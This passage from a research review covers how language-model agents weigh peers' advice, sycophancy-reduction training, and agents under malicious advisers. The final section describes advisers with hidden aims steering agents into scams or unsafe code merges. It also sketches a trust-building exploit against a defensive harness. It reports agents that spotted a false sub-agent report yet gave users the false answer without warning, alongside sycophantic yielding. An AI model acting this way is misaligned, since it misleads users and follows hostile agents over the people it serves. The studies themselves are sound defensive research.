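To improve both rates, an agent needs evidence about the answer that doesn't come from its peers. Hussain and Nielbo expected step-by-step reasoning to supply such evidence when the model could complete the derivation. In the reasoning-first condition, the model saw its peers' answers and could then write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving its own answer. This takes far more computing than answering with a single letter, so they tested it on 300 questions each from MMLU and SimpleQA, and on all of GPQA.

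Across MMLU, resistance rose by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, but either increase could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer after the researchers divided MMLU's 57 subjects into two groups. In 20 subjects, such as mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, a person can usually work out the answer from the question and general principles. The other 37, such as law, history and anatomy, depend mostly on recall.

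| MMLU subjects | Resistance, immediate answer → reasoning first | Receptivity, immediate answer → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable (20) | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Recall (37) | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

On the derivable subjects, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Sensitivity rose from about 0.87 to 1.37 while the threshold stayed near 0.1, as expected if the models got better at telling correct advice from misleading advice. On the recall subjects, neither rate changed reliably and sensitivity stayed at 0.91. The models were less accurate on the derivable subjects (66.0%) than on the recall subjects (79.2%), so easier questions can't explain the difference.

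The improvement on derivable subjects would raise accuracy by about 3.8 points if the peer were equally accurate and its errors were independent. This estimate is rough, because the margin of error runs from 2.0 to 12.4 points for resistance and from 0.4 to 19.2 for receptivity. The true gain in receptivity could therefore be close to zero.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into derivable and recall after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU and not on the other two tests, so the division could fit the data by luck. They checked it in two ways. A rater who knew only the written criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, disagreeing about astronomy, so they had applied the criterion consistently. When they split each list of subjects in half, the difference between derivable and recall subjects appeared in both halves, so no small group of subjects produced the result. But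 both checks reuse the same benchmark, and Hussain and Nielbo accept that confirmation has to come from new models or a new test.

The results on GPQA are a problem for the explanation. An expert could derive the answers to many of its physics and chemistry questions, yet reasoning raised resistance by 4.7 points and cut receptivity by 10.0 on this benchmark. Hussain and Nielbo reply that these models can rarely derive such answers, and cite the models' solo accuracy of 36.9%. But that figure comes from immediate answers, so it doesn't show how often the models succeed when they reason.

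The experiment also has no condition in which a model reasons without peers. The receptivity test uses questions that the model got wrong when it had to answer at once. Given room to reason, the model would solve some of them alone, and the test would count those as accepted corrections. The 9.6-point gain on derivable subjects could therefore come largely from better problem-solving, with no change in how the model uses advice. The final answers would be just as accurate either way, but a designer deciding whether to show an agent its peers' answers needs to know how reasoning with peers compares to reasoning alone, which the experiment didn't measure.

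The experiment included no closed models, so it is unknown how far these results apply to current commercial systems. The baseline was a model with its thinking switched off that answered with a single letter, whereas many recent models reason by default. It is an open question whether an instruction to stand firm would make models that already reason first reject as much additional correct advice.

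### Why step-by-step reasoning lowered receptivity elsewhere

Qu and colleagues also told models to reason step by step, and receptivity fell from 52.7% to 32.5%. On MMLU's derivable subjects, receptivity rose instead. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

One plausible cause is that the models in the experiment by Qu and colleagues reasoned both before and after seeing their peers' responses, and could reread their earlier reasoning. The models in the other experiment had no earlier reasoning to reread.

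The visible first argument can't be the only cause, because Hussain and Nielbo also found that reasoning lowered receptivity on GPQA and SimpleQA, by 10.0 and 7.3 points, with no earlier reasoning in view. Working through a question can evidently make a model less open to correction when it reaches a wrong answer. The loss in the experiment by Qu and colleagues was about twice as large, and the visible first argument may account for some of the difference.

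Reasoning before the first answer also changes which questions are left to correct. A model that reasons from the start has already solved the questions that reasoning can solve, so more of the same reasoning probably won't fix its remaining errors. The models in the larger experiment gave their first answers immediately, and reasoning could still correct many of those answers. This difference could produce opposite results even if both groups of models treated their peers' advice the same way.

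The models differ in size too, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in one experiment and 14 to 70 billion in the other. Smaller models are likely to complete fewer derivations, and one result fits this. When the six peers disagreed, 16.3% of the harmful changes were to an option no peer had chosen, and step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 23.3%. Faulty reasoning may have produced those answers. The prompts also asked for different amounts of work. Qu and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, whereas responses in the other experiment typically ran to about 2,000 characters.

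The choice of tasks explains less than it might seem to. Four of the seven datasets that Qu and colleagues used are puzzles whose answers follow from the question, such as keeping track of objects as people swap them. If having a derivable answer were enough for reasoning to raise receptivity, it should have done so on those four. The published results on reasoning are averaged over all seven datasets, so receptivity may have risen on the four puzzles without the average showing it.

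Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent derive the answer, where it can, before seeing its peers' answers. Their own models, however, could already see those answers when they reasoned. The recommended order is closer to the one Qu and colleagues tested, in which receptivity fell by 20 points. Reasoning first does prevent peers from influencing the reasoning, and Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier work in which a suggested answer steered a model's reasoning without appearing in it. But if the agent then rereads its own argument while weighing the advice, it may defend that argument.

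An experiment could separate most of these causes. The same models would reason alone, then answer again after receiving correct or misleading advice. They would see their earlier reasoning in one condition but not in another. In a third condition, they would reason a second time without peers, which would show how much of any improvement comes from the advice.

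## Training agents to resist, and training them to do both

Most instructions to stand firm only make an agent less willing to switch answers. Training, unlike instructions, changes the model itself, so it might teach the agent when to switch. Whether it does depends largely on the examples, because an agent trained only on misleading advice can score perfectly by rejecting everything, and one trained only on corrections can do so by accepting everything.

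### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed training on both kinds of advice together. Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training, takes its examples from conversations about trivia between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It has five steps:

1. Both models answer a question independently, then take turns until they agree or have used up four turns. At each turn the speaker writes several replies, each under a different prompt. Some prompts tell it to persuade the other model through logic, emotion or claims of expertise, and others tell it to always agree or always disagree. Each reply starts its own branch, so the conversations form a tree.
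2. A program scores every reply. The score is 1 if the reply's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus the scores of all the replies made directly to it.
3. The program compares replies made at the same point in the same conversation and marks the one with the higher score as preferred. A language model checks that the two replies really give different answers, and the program discards the pair if they don't.
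4. Pairs that reward resisting outnumber pairs that reward accepting, so the researchers drop the surplus.
5. The model being trained first learns to imitate the preferred replies. It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

The scoring rule credits a reply for what it leads to. For example, a reply that sticks to the right answer and leads to two more right replies scores 3. Another reply at the same point that gives in, ending the conversation on a wrong answer, scores 0. A reply that says only "I disagree" can also score well if the right answer comes later.

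Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared this method with resist-only and accept-only training by testing the agents on new conversations. In half of the conversations, a right answer was followed by a wrong one, and in the other half the order was reversed.

| Model | Training | Keeps the right answer | Accepts the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
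| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Resist-only training made Mistral keep its right answers 39 points more often and accept correct advice 43 points less often, so the loss was about as large as the gain. This trade-off doesn't fully explain the 70B model's results, because that model also became slightly worse at resisting. Some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all, which counts as a failure on both halves of the test. Its 48-point loss in acceptance is therefore only partly due to over-correction, in which training against gullibility makes an agent reject valid corrections too. Refusals may have affected the smaller models as well, since Llama-3.1-8B's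 solo accuracy on trivia fell from 61.6% to 32.0% after the same training.

Balanced training improved both rates in the two Llama models. For the 70B model, sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 while the threshold for accepting advice moved only from −0.1 to 0.2, so most of the change was better discernment. Mistral's rate of accepting corrections fell by 6 points, but its rate of keeping right answers rose by 28 points. On this test, the two small models had an *R* + *P* below 1 before training, and all three models were above 1 afterwards. Accept-only training did little even to increase acceptance, which rose by about 5 points in the 70B model and fell slightly in the other two.

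These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same procedure produced the test and training conversations. The 70B model still did well on other tests. The share of false claims it adopted from a persistent adversary fell from 60.8% to 22.7%, not much higher than after resist-only training, and its accuracy when answering alone did not fall.

The smaller models did less well, so most of the evidence for balanced training comes from one large model. Mistral adopted 41.8% of the adversary's claims after balanced training, down from 44.0%. On questions about common misconceptions, balanced training made both small models easier to mislead, with Mistral's rate rising from 31.1% to 55.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 32.8% to 44.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's solo accuracy on trivia also dropped by 7 points.

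### A trained agent in a team

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had the 70B model discuss 1,000 trivia questions with an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. When neither model was trained, accuracy depended heavily on which one answered first. It was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first than when the weaker one did, a gap equal to 82% of the difference between the two models' solo accuracies. When the stronger model went first, discussion with the weaker one lowered its accuracy almost to the weaker model's level.

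The cause is the order in which the models read each other's answers. They give their first answers independently, so the model that answers first is also the first to read a rival answer and the first that might yield to it.

Balanced training of the 70B model raised the team's average accuracy across the two speaking orders from 71.7% to 74.2%. When the trained model went first, it finished 2.1 points below its solo accuracy, a drop equal to 18% of the difference between the two models. With accept-only training, the drop was 51% of that difference. The resist-only model disagreed with everything and sometimes refused to answer, which lowered its partner's accuracy.

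The benefit carried over to yes-or-no questions that need several steps of commonsense reasoning, although the training had used only trivia. The untrained team scored 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With the trained 70B model, the team scored 77.7% and 78.5% respectively. Training removed the penalty for letting the 70B model go first, but the best score was still 78.5%, so a designer who knows which model is stronger could do as well by letting the weaker one answer first. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that there may be no single stronger model, in which case training has a clearer advantage.

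In the team experiments, only one of the two partners was trained. In 11 of 20 sampled conversations, the trained model tried to persuade its partner by repeating itself. Repetition works on a partner that gives way easily, and it helps the team because the trained model is usually right. The experiments don't show how two trained models would settle a disagreement, since neither would be as easy to persuade by repetition.

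### How the trained model decides when to switch

To find out what the trained Llama-3.1-8B responded to, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues collected cases in which another model had proposed a different answer and the trained model had either adopted it or kept its own. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted each decision from six measurements:

- the probability the trained model gave its own answer
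- the probability it gave the proposed answer
- how much the untrained version's answers varied when the researchers asked it 20 times
- how confident each of the two messages sounded (two measurements)
- whether the proposed answer was right

The prediction was correct 96.4% of the time. With only the two probabilities it was still correct 95.9% of the time, and none of the other measurements was statistically significant. According to the researchers, the model switches when it finds the proposed answer likely and its own unlikely. (The signs in their table of weights run the other way, perhaps because of how they coded the outcome.)

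This suggests how a model can tell good advice from bad without knowing anything about its peers. A model often can't produce the right name but recognizes it as more likely once someone suggests it. Comparing two answers to the same question uses more information than measuring the model's confidence in its first answer, a signal Hu found too weak to block only the harmful changes. The comparison also keeps a confident tone from swaying the model.

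The comparison fails when the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one. An agent trained this way would then give up a right answer for a popular misconception, and the smaller models' results on misconceptions are consistent with this. The risk is greater in teams made up of copies of one model, because the copies tend to assign high probability to the same wrong answers.

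### Training on right answers among mixed peers

Persuasion-Balanced Training rewards particular replies. Song and colleagues took a simpler approach. They showed a model its peers' answers and rewarded it for a correct final answer. They tested the trained models on their benchmark KAIROS, a simulated quiz of 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving.

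Each model first answers alone. It then reads four earlier rounds of the quiz and the answers that three to six scripted peers give to the current question. The experimenters choose those answers based on the model's own. If the model was right, a peer repeats the right answer or proposes the wrong option that the model finds most or least plausible. If the model was wrong, a peer repeats the mistake, proposes another plausible wrong option, or gives the right answer.

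KAIROS reports the share of right answers a model keeps and the share of wrong answers it corrects. These measures differ from resistance and receptivity because they include cases where peers agree with the model or propose a different wrong answer. The benchmark also reports robustness, which is the change in accuracy from answering alone to answering among peers, expressed as a percentage of solo accuracy.

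Song and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate short correct answers. In reinforcement learning, which used a method called GRPO, a model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. Only some reinforcement-learning runs included peers' answers in the training questions. The table averages the published results over the five models and four subject areas. For reinforcement learning, it uses the version that rewarded correct answers and let the model reason freely.

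| Training | Accuracy alone | Accuracy among peers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with peers | 54.1% | 45.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, without peers | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, with peers | 65.6% | 60.8% |

Reinforcement learning with peers gave the highest accuracy when peers were present, but the presence of peers still lowered the models' accuracy by just under 5 points, as it had before training. Nearly all of the improvement came from the models solving more problems on their own. Some of that gain probably came from reasoning before answering, which the reinforcement-learning prompts required and the standard test prompt did not.

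After training without peers, the models were slightly more accurate alone, but the drop in their accuracy when they worked with peers doubled to 10 points. An agent's solo accuracy after training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a team.

Reinforcement learning with peers, the paper's best method, seems to have left robustness about unchanged. On the averages in the appendix, accuracy fell 7.3% below its solo level in models trained this way and 7.7% below it in untrained models. These averages don't support the abstract's claim that the method reduced robustness.

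Supervised fine-tuning did the most harm. On average, it lowered the share of right answers that models kept by 16 points and raised the share of wrong answers they corrected by 7. The models seem to have learned to copy their peers. When Llama-3.2-3B had missed a question and its peers gave the right answer, it accepted that answer 94.5% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 44.1%, but fine-tuned models did worse when peers proposed a plausible wrong answer.

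One-sided examples can also do harm in the other direction. In one version of the reinforcement learning, the model trained only on questions it had first got wrong, where keeping the first answer never earns a reward. Qwen2.5-14B trained this way scored 72.5% alone and 50.7% among peers, compared with 75.6% and 70.8% when trained on all questions. This resembles accept-only training, although the researchers chose those questions to concentrate on hard cases, not to make the model agreeable.

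KAIROS also varies how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, which it calls trust. Past agreement made untrained Qwen2.5-14B much easier to mislead but only a little easier to correct. When peers proposed an implausible wrong answer, the model kept 73.6% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it before and 51.2% if they always had. Between the same two conditions, its acceptance of right answers rose from 67.1% to 72.5%. Past agreement is also weak evidence of a peer's competence, because peers can share the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. Teaching an agent to use a peer's actual record of accuracy is a separate task.

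### Evidence from users who push back

Other researchers have trained models to resist users and then checked whether they still accept corrections. Their results bear on teams only indirectly, but a finding by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) makes them more relevant. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, they gave four recent commercial models questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. Models therefore seem to give way to users largely because the text contains a claim, as a peer's message also does.

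Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured over-correction in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. For each of 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a user suggested the right answer while admitting to being unsure. The table gives the share of these corrections that each model accepted.

| Model | Prompt to reason step by step | Fine-tuning against sycophancy | GRPO | SMART |
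|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 75.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% | 72.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 79.6% |

After fine-tuning on synthetic examples of disagreeing with users who are wrong, the models rejected more than half of the valid corrections. It is unclear how many of these rejections the training caused, because the comparison has no baseline in which a model without this fine-tuning answers in the ordinary way. The step-by-step prompt is at best a rough substitute for that baseline, since it also changes how the model answers.

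SMART, a method from Beigi and colleagues, has a model explore many lines of reasoning about a misleading question, branching more widely where the model is less certain of its next word. It rewards each step according to how much the step reduces uncertainty about the right answer, and gives the whole line of reasoning another reward if it reaches the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that received high rewards.

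After SMART training, Qwen2.5-7B was right 59.6% of the time when a user challenged its answer without giving a reason. Before training, it was right 13.2% of the time under the same challenge and 57.8% of the time without any challenge. When the user put forward a wrong belief, the SMART model was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a model fine-tuned against sycophancy. On these tests, the fine-tuned model was both easier to mislead and harder to correct than the SMART model.

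SMART's training questions, like the fine-tuning examples, contained misleading users. Agents still accepted corrections often after SMART training, which suggests that one-sided examples do less harm when training rewards reasoning toward the truth rather than disagreeing. But GRPO also rewarded right answers, and agents trained with it accepted far fewer corrections, so rewarding the outcome alone may not be enough.

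### Joint training and shared components

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, made the same comparison as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, but with users. They used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: to keep right answers when a user suggested a wrong one, to correct wrong answers after reading a reference note that supported the correction, or to do both. They tested each model on four question sets, for 16 combinations of model and question set.

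Training agents only to resist pressure often made them better at keeping right answers but worse at correcting wrong ones. On a fact-checking test, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way abandoned 33 percentage points fewer of its right answers after reading the note, but it also corrected 54 points fewer of its wrong ones. This training improved both behaviors in only 3 of the 16 combinations, while joint training improved both in 9.

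The paper emphasizes the seven cases in which joint training fell short, three of them with Qwen3-8B. Before training, that model abandoned only 17% of its correct answers on average, compared with 50% to 74% for the other three models, so it had less room to improve. The test may also be easier than the choice an agent faces among peers. In the test, unsupported claims are always wrong and reference notes are always right, so a model could do well by trusting notes and ignoring claims, without judging any answer on its merits.

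Ma and colleagues then looked for the parts of the models that drive each behavior. They ranked neurons (the individual units in a model's layers) and attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier text) by how strongly they influenced the choice between the right and wrong answers. On one test, 32 to 45 of the 50 most influential neurons for giving way, depending on the model, were also among the 50 most influential for justified correction. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 of the top 50.

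They also compared the directions in which a user's pressure and the reference note shifted a model's internal activity. The similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

The similarity of directions is the weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues measured both shifts against a prompt with no second message, so some of the similarity may come only from the presence of that message. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calculated a related similarity of 0.785 between giving way and self-correction, then withdrew it after finding values of 0.6 to 0.9 with randomly shuffled labels. Lee compared answers that changed with answers that didn't, so this doesn't refute Ma and colleagues' result, but it does show that a high similarity can mean very little.

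Shapira and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they altered the models and observed the effects. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found the 1,000 weights (about one in ten million) that contributed most to giving way to users and set them to zero. Both models then gave way to users less, even with new questions and wording, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources, even though the researchers had not used any such sources to choose the weights.

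When the researchers searched separately for the weights that support accepting claims from reliable sources, about a third of them matched the first set. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviors therefore share some weights, but most of the selected weights differ.

Their results for commercial models fit this. Claude Opus 5 looks less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's answer 21% of the time compared with 78%, but it also adopted a reliable source's answer much less often (27% compared with 98%).

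Shapira and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy with prompts and, in open models, by adjusting internal activity. The more a remedy lowered adoption of the user's answers, the more it lowered adoption of the source's, with a correlation of 0.87 among the commercial models and 0.90 among the open ones. These rates combine right and wrong claims in equal numbers, so the correlation shows that the remedies made models less responsive to both the user and the source, but not whether the models got worse at telling right claims from wrong ones.

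### Room to reason

Lee's experiment suggests that some of the link between the two behaviors comes from testing models without giving them room to think. Lee had four models of up to 8 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions immediately, then challenged them with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a reply before answering again. In the comparisons below, the reply was limited to 96 or 1,024 tokens.

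| Model and test | Right answers abandoned, short → long reply | Wrong answers corrected, short → long reply | Effect of the challenge on accuracy, short → long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 8.4% → 13.6% | 12.3% → 43.2% | −1.3 → +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 13.0% → 12.6% | 21.8% → 43.1% | −2.6 → +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science questions | 3.6% → 3.6% | 21.3% → 49.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 points |

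Longer replies greatly increased the number of corrections but had much less effect on the number of abandoned answers. A third model, OLMo-2 7B, showed the same pattern with smaller gains. A test that cuts replies short would therefore make the challenge look harmful when it can be useful.

The user's challenge contained no information, so these corrections must have come from the models' own reasoning. As in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, no model had the chance to reason alone, so much of the gain might have appeared without the user.

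Lee also tested whether giving way and self-correction depend on the same internal signal. Using only wrong first answers, Lee trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity after the challenge which answers it would change, then applied the classifier to right first answers. With short replies, the classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after allowing for the model's confidence. With long replies, it added nothing. The activity was recorded before the reply in both cases, so the difference must arise while the model reasons. A general readiness to change seems to decide the outcome when the model has to answer quickly, and to matter less when it can work the question out.

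### How far the two behaviors can be separated

The training results rule out a fixed trade-off between resisting misleading advice and accepting correct advice. Balanced training raised both rates in two Llama models, and joint training did so in most of the combinations that Ma and colleagues tried. The internal evidence doesn't contradict this. Abandoning a right answer and correcting a wrong one both require a model to replace its first answer with something it has just read, so we should expect the two behaviors to share some machinery. Training may teach the model when to use that machinery without creating separate machinery for each behavior.

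This reading would explain why cruder interventions affect both correction and harmful yielding. Removing weights or pushing a model's activity in one direction acts on the shared part whether or not the first answer was right. Ma and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by steering only along the part of each direction that the other lacked. On the one test they used, the number of settings that improved correction without increasing harmful yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

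Lee instead steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its first answer when a classifier labeled that answer as right and, in some versions, toward changing it otherwise. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Similar steering raised it by 6.9 points when it used perfect knowledge of which first answers were right. Steering could therefore make the model keep or change its answers, but the classifier did not identify the right ones accurately enough.

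Training can improve that knowledge only up to a point, because the trained models judge an answer by how plausible they find it. In the hardest case in KAIROS, peers propose the wrong option that the model considers most likely. Qwen2.5-14B kept 54.0% of its right answers in this case before reinforcement learning and 57.7% afterwards. For questions like these, an agent needs an independent check, such as a completed derivation or a retrieved document, because the wrong answer already seems plausible to it.

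## Advisers with hidden aims in agentic tasks

An agent that accepts a plausible wrong answer on a quiz gets one question wrong, but an agent that browses the web or maintains software acts on the advice it accepts, and its adviser may want it to fail. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026 on such tasks and found that a malicious adviser cut their success rate by more than half. The two remedies they tried prevented many of these failures but also removed most of the benefit of good advice.

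### What a malicious adviser can do

The models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on three kinds of task:

- Web navigation (4 tasks): follow links through text versions of real websites, some of them scams or virus pages, to a safe download of a free game demo before running out of moves.
- Online buying (10 tasks): choose the best of several offers for an item such as a car or a tablet, avoiding scams.
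- Code merging (10 tasks): choose which of four proposed changes to add to a program without making it unsafe.

Another model, GPT-5, gave a sentence or two of advice at each decision. In its helpful role it knew the best option and argued for it, and in its malicious role it argued against the best option or for a bad one. The agent's instructions described the advice only as what "another player thinks you should do", with no hint that the player might be hostile.

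The malicious advisers often made specific arguments. In one code-merging task, the safe change added a check to block a trick that sends users to an outside site after they log in. The helpful adviser recommended this change because it was simple. The malicious adviser called the check flimsy, described unusual web addresses that might get past it, and also criticized the other three changes.

| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
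|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online buying | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

On average, malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Being good at a task did little to protect a model from malicious advice. DeepSeek and Gemini both solved every web navigation task alone, but with a malicious adviser DeepSeek solved 25% and Gemini 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 75% to zero in web navigation, but only from 70% to 60% in code merging.

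There are only four navigation tasks, so each one changes a model's score by 25 points, and these comparisons between models are weak evidence. But the average drop is much too large to be due to chance.

Online buying and code merging each involve a single decision, so their scores can be used to estimate resistance (*R*) and receptivity (*P*) roughly. Assuming that malicious advice never led a model to the right choice and helpful advice never led it away from one, resistance was about 61% and receptivity about 95% in code merging, compared with 32% and 74% in buying. *R* + *P* is therefore about 1.56 for code merging and 1.06 for buying. Both sums exceed 1, so the models had some discernment, though very little in buying.

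Unlike ordinary peers, these advisers knew the answer. A well-meaning real peer is sometimes wrong, so its advice would be worth less than the 19.9 points measured here. A real attacker may also know less about the task than this one did.

### Judgment that agents do not use

To find out why the agents failed, Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (serves it as well as possible). Harmful actions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones +0.54, and all six models rated the two kinds differently. They conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too naively.

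The ratings support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In the original tasks, the agent had to reply with only a letter or a number, whereas asking for a rating makes it evaluate the action. An agent would produce these results if it trusted its adviser too much, but also if it never evaluated the advice. Some ratings were also closer to zero than the overall averages. Claude Opus 4.8 rated harmful actions at only −0.17, and the models' average rating for helpful links in web navigation was just +0.05, perhaps because every page there looked dangerous.

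There is more direct evidence that agents can notice a problem and still pass it on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with a web search, a code runner, and a sub-agent (another language model that does part of the work and reports back). They altered what each tool returned, then counted how often the false content replaced correct answers the agent had given without the tool.

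Agents replaced 56.4% of these right answers with false ones when search results were altered, 33.5% when calculations were altered, and 26.8% when sub-agent summaries were altered. On a harder task, answering questions about long documents, they replaced 91.9% when the sub-agent's report contained a false claim. In some of the available records of the agents' reasoning, an agent questioned the report, stated the correct answer, and then gave the user the false one. The agents rarely warned the user about the conflict.

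The researchers planted the errors in that experiment, so the tools had no aims of their own. But the agent sees only the message, and a sub-agent with hidden aims could send the same message.

### How the vigilance harness works

If an agent can judge an action when asked, a designer can build that question into the system. Robinson and colleagues did this with what they call a vigilance harness, which is software that controls what the model sees and how its replies lead to an action. It sends the model three queries in separate conversations, so that the adviser's argument can't influence the model's own choice:

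1. The model reads the advice and states which action it recommends.
2. Without seeing the advice, the model rates that action from −1 to 1. This rating is *v*.
3. Again without seeing the advice, the model chooses an action of its own.

The harness also keeps a level of trust in the adviser, λ, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. It treats the rating as evidence about the adviser's intentions, taking (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood of such advice from a helpful adviser and (1 − *v*)/2 as its likelihood from a malicious one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the adviser is helpful:

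*b* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)]

Trust moves only part of the way toward *b*, and moves further when the rating is extreme:

new λ = λ + α|*v*|(*b* − λ)

Here α is a step size, which is 0.5 in the experiments. Finally, the harness weights the agent's own choice by τ, the agent's estimated success rate when working alone, and the advised action by the new λ. It takes the action with the greater total weight, so when the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only if λ is greater than τ.

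Take an agent with a τ of 0.7 that receives its first message. Trust is 0.5, so *b* is (1 + *v*)/2 and differs from λ by *v*/2. For a positive rating,

new λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × *v* × *v*/2 = 0.5 + 0.25*v*²

A rating of 0.6 raises trust only to 0.59, so the agent keeps its own choice. It follows contrary advice only if the rating *v* is above about 0.89, because 0.25*v*² must exceed 0.2. Even a perfect rating raises trust only to 0.75, so an agent that succeeds more than 75% of the time alone would reject every contrary first message, however good the advised action looked. Qwen3.8-27B was in this position, having solved 80% of the buying tasks alone.

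The ratings help explain why, with the harness, good advice helped more in some tasks than in others. In code merging, helpful actions had an average rating of +0.92, and a helpful adviser raised success with the harness to 83.3%, about 17 points above working alone. In online buying, the average rating was +0.65, and the gain was only 4 points.

### Whether trust lasts from one task to the next

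Robinson and colleagues describe trust as an evolving estimate but don't say whether it carries over between tasks. Their results suggest that it restarts at 0.5 each time. In one run they fixed τ at 0.8, above the 0.75 that trust can reach after one message. If trust had carried over in code merging, two helpful messages rated +0.92 would have raised it to 0.84, and the agents would have followed nearly all the later advice. Instead, the agents solved 68.3% of the tasks, about the same as with no adviser.

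At the other extreme, with τ at 0.2, the agents solved no buying or code-merging tasks with the malicious adviser and all of them with the helpful one. A restart explains this too, since the worst possible rating lowers trust from 0.5 only to 0.25, which is still above τ, so the harness follows the advice of either adviser.

In these two tasks, the harness therefore never learned who was reliable. It judged each adviser on one message.

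Letting trust build up would create a different weakness, because the agent's final choice depends on λ and not directly on the rating of the current action. Suppose an adviser has raised its λ to 0.84 with two excellent recommendations, then proposes a harmful action that the model rates at −0.5. Trust drops to 0.79, which is still above a τ of 0.7, so the agent takes the action despite the negative rating. An adviser could exploit this by giving good advice until it reaches a decision that affects its hidden aims. The published tests don't cover this case, because their adviser was either helpful or malicious throughout. A designer could guard against the attack by making the agent refuse any advised action with a negative rating.

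### What the harness and a warning cost

The other remedy was to warn the agent in its instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and to tell it to follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. The table compares average success rates, with the last column assuming equal numbers of malicious and helpful advisers.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Half of each |
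|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| Advice with warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Advice with harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

When advice was malicious, the harness raised success rates by 36.4 points and the warning raised them by 18.1. When advice was helpful, the harness lowered success rates by 17.2 points and the warning lowered them by 15.6. Robinson and colleagues attribute these reductions to the models' high success rates when working alone, which leave little to gain from listening. But without either remedy, helpful advice had raised success rates by 19.9 points, and the harness eliminated 86% of that gain.

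Whether either remedy pays depends on how many advisers are malicious. If that share is *m*, the harness breaks even when

36.4 × *m* = 17.2 × (1 − *m*)

which gives an *m* of about 32%. For the warning, the break-even share is about 46%. These shares follow from the published averages, and no experiment has tested them with a mixed group of advisers.

A designer can also remove the adviser, which is better than unprotected advice once more than 33% of advisers are malicious. On these averages, the harness is the best choice only when the malicious share is between 32% and 39%. Below that range unprotected advice is better, and above it having no adviser is better. The warning is never the best choice, because having no adviser is better whenever the warning improves on unprotected advice.

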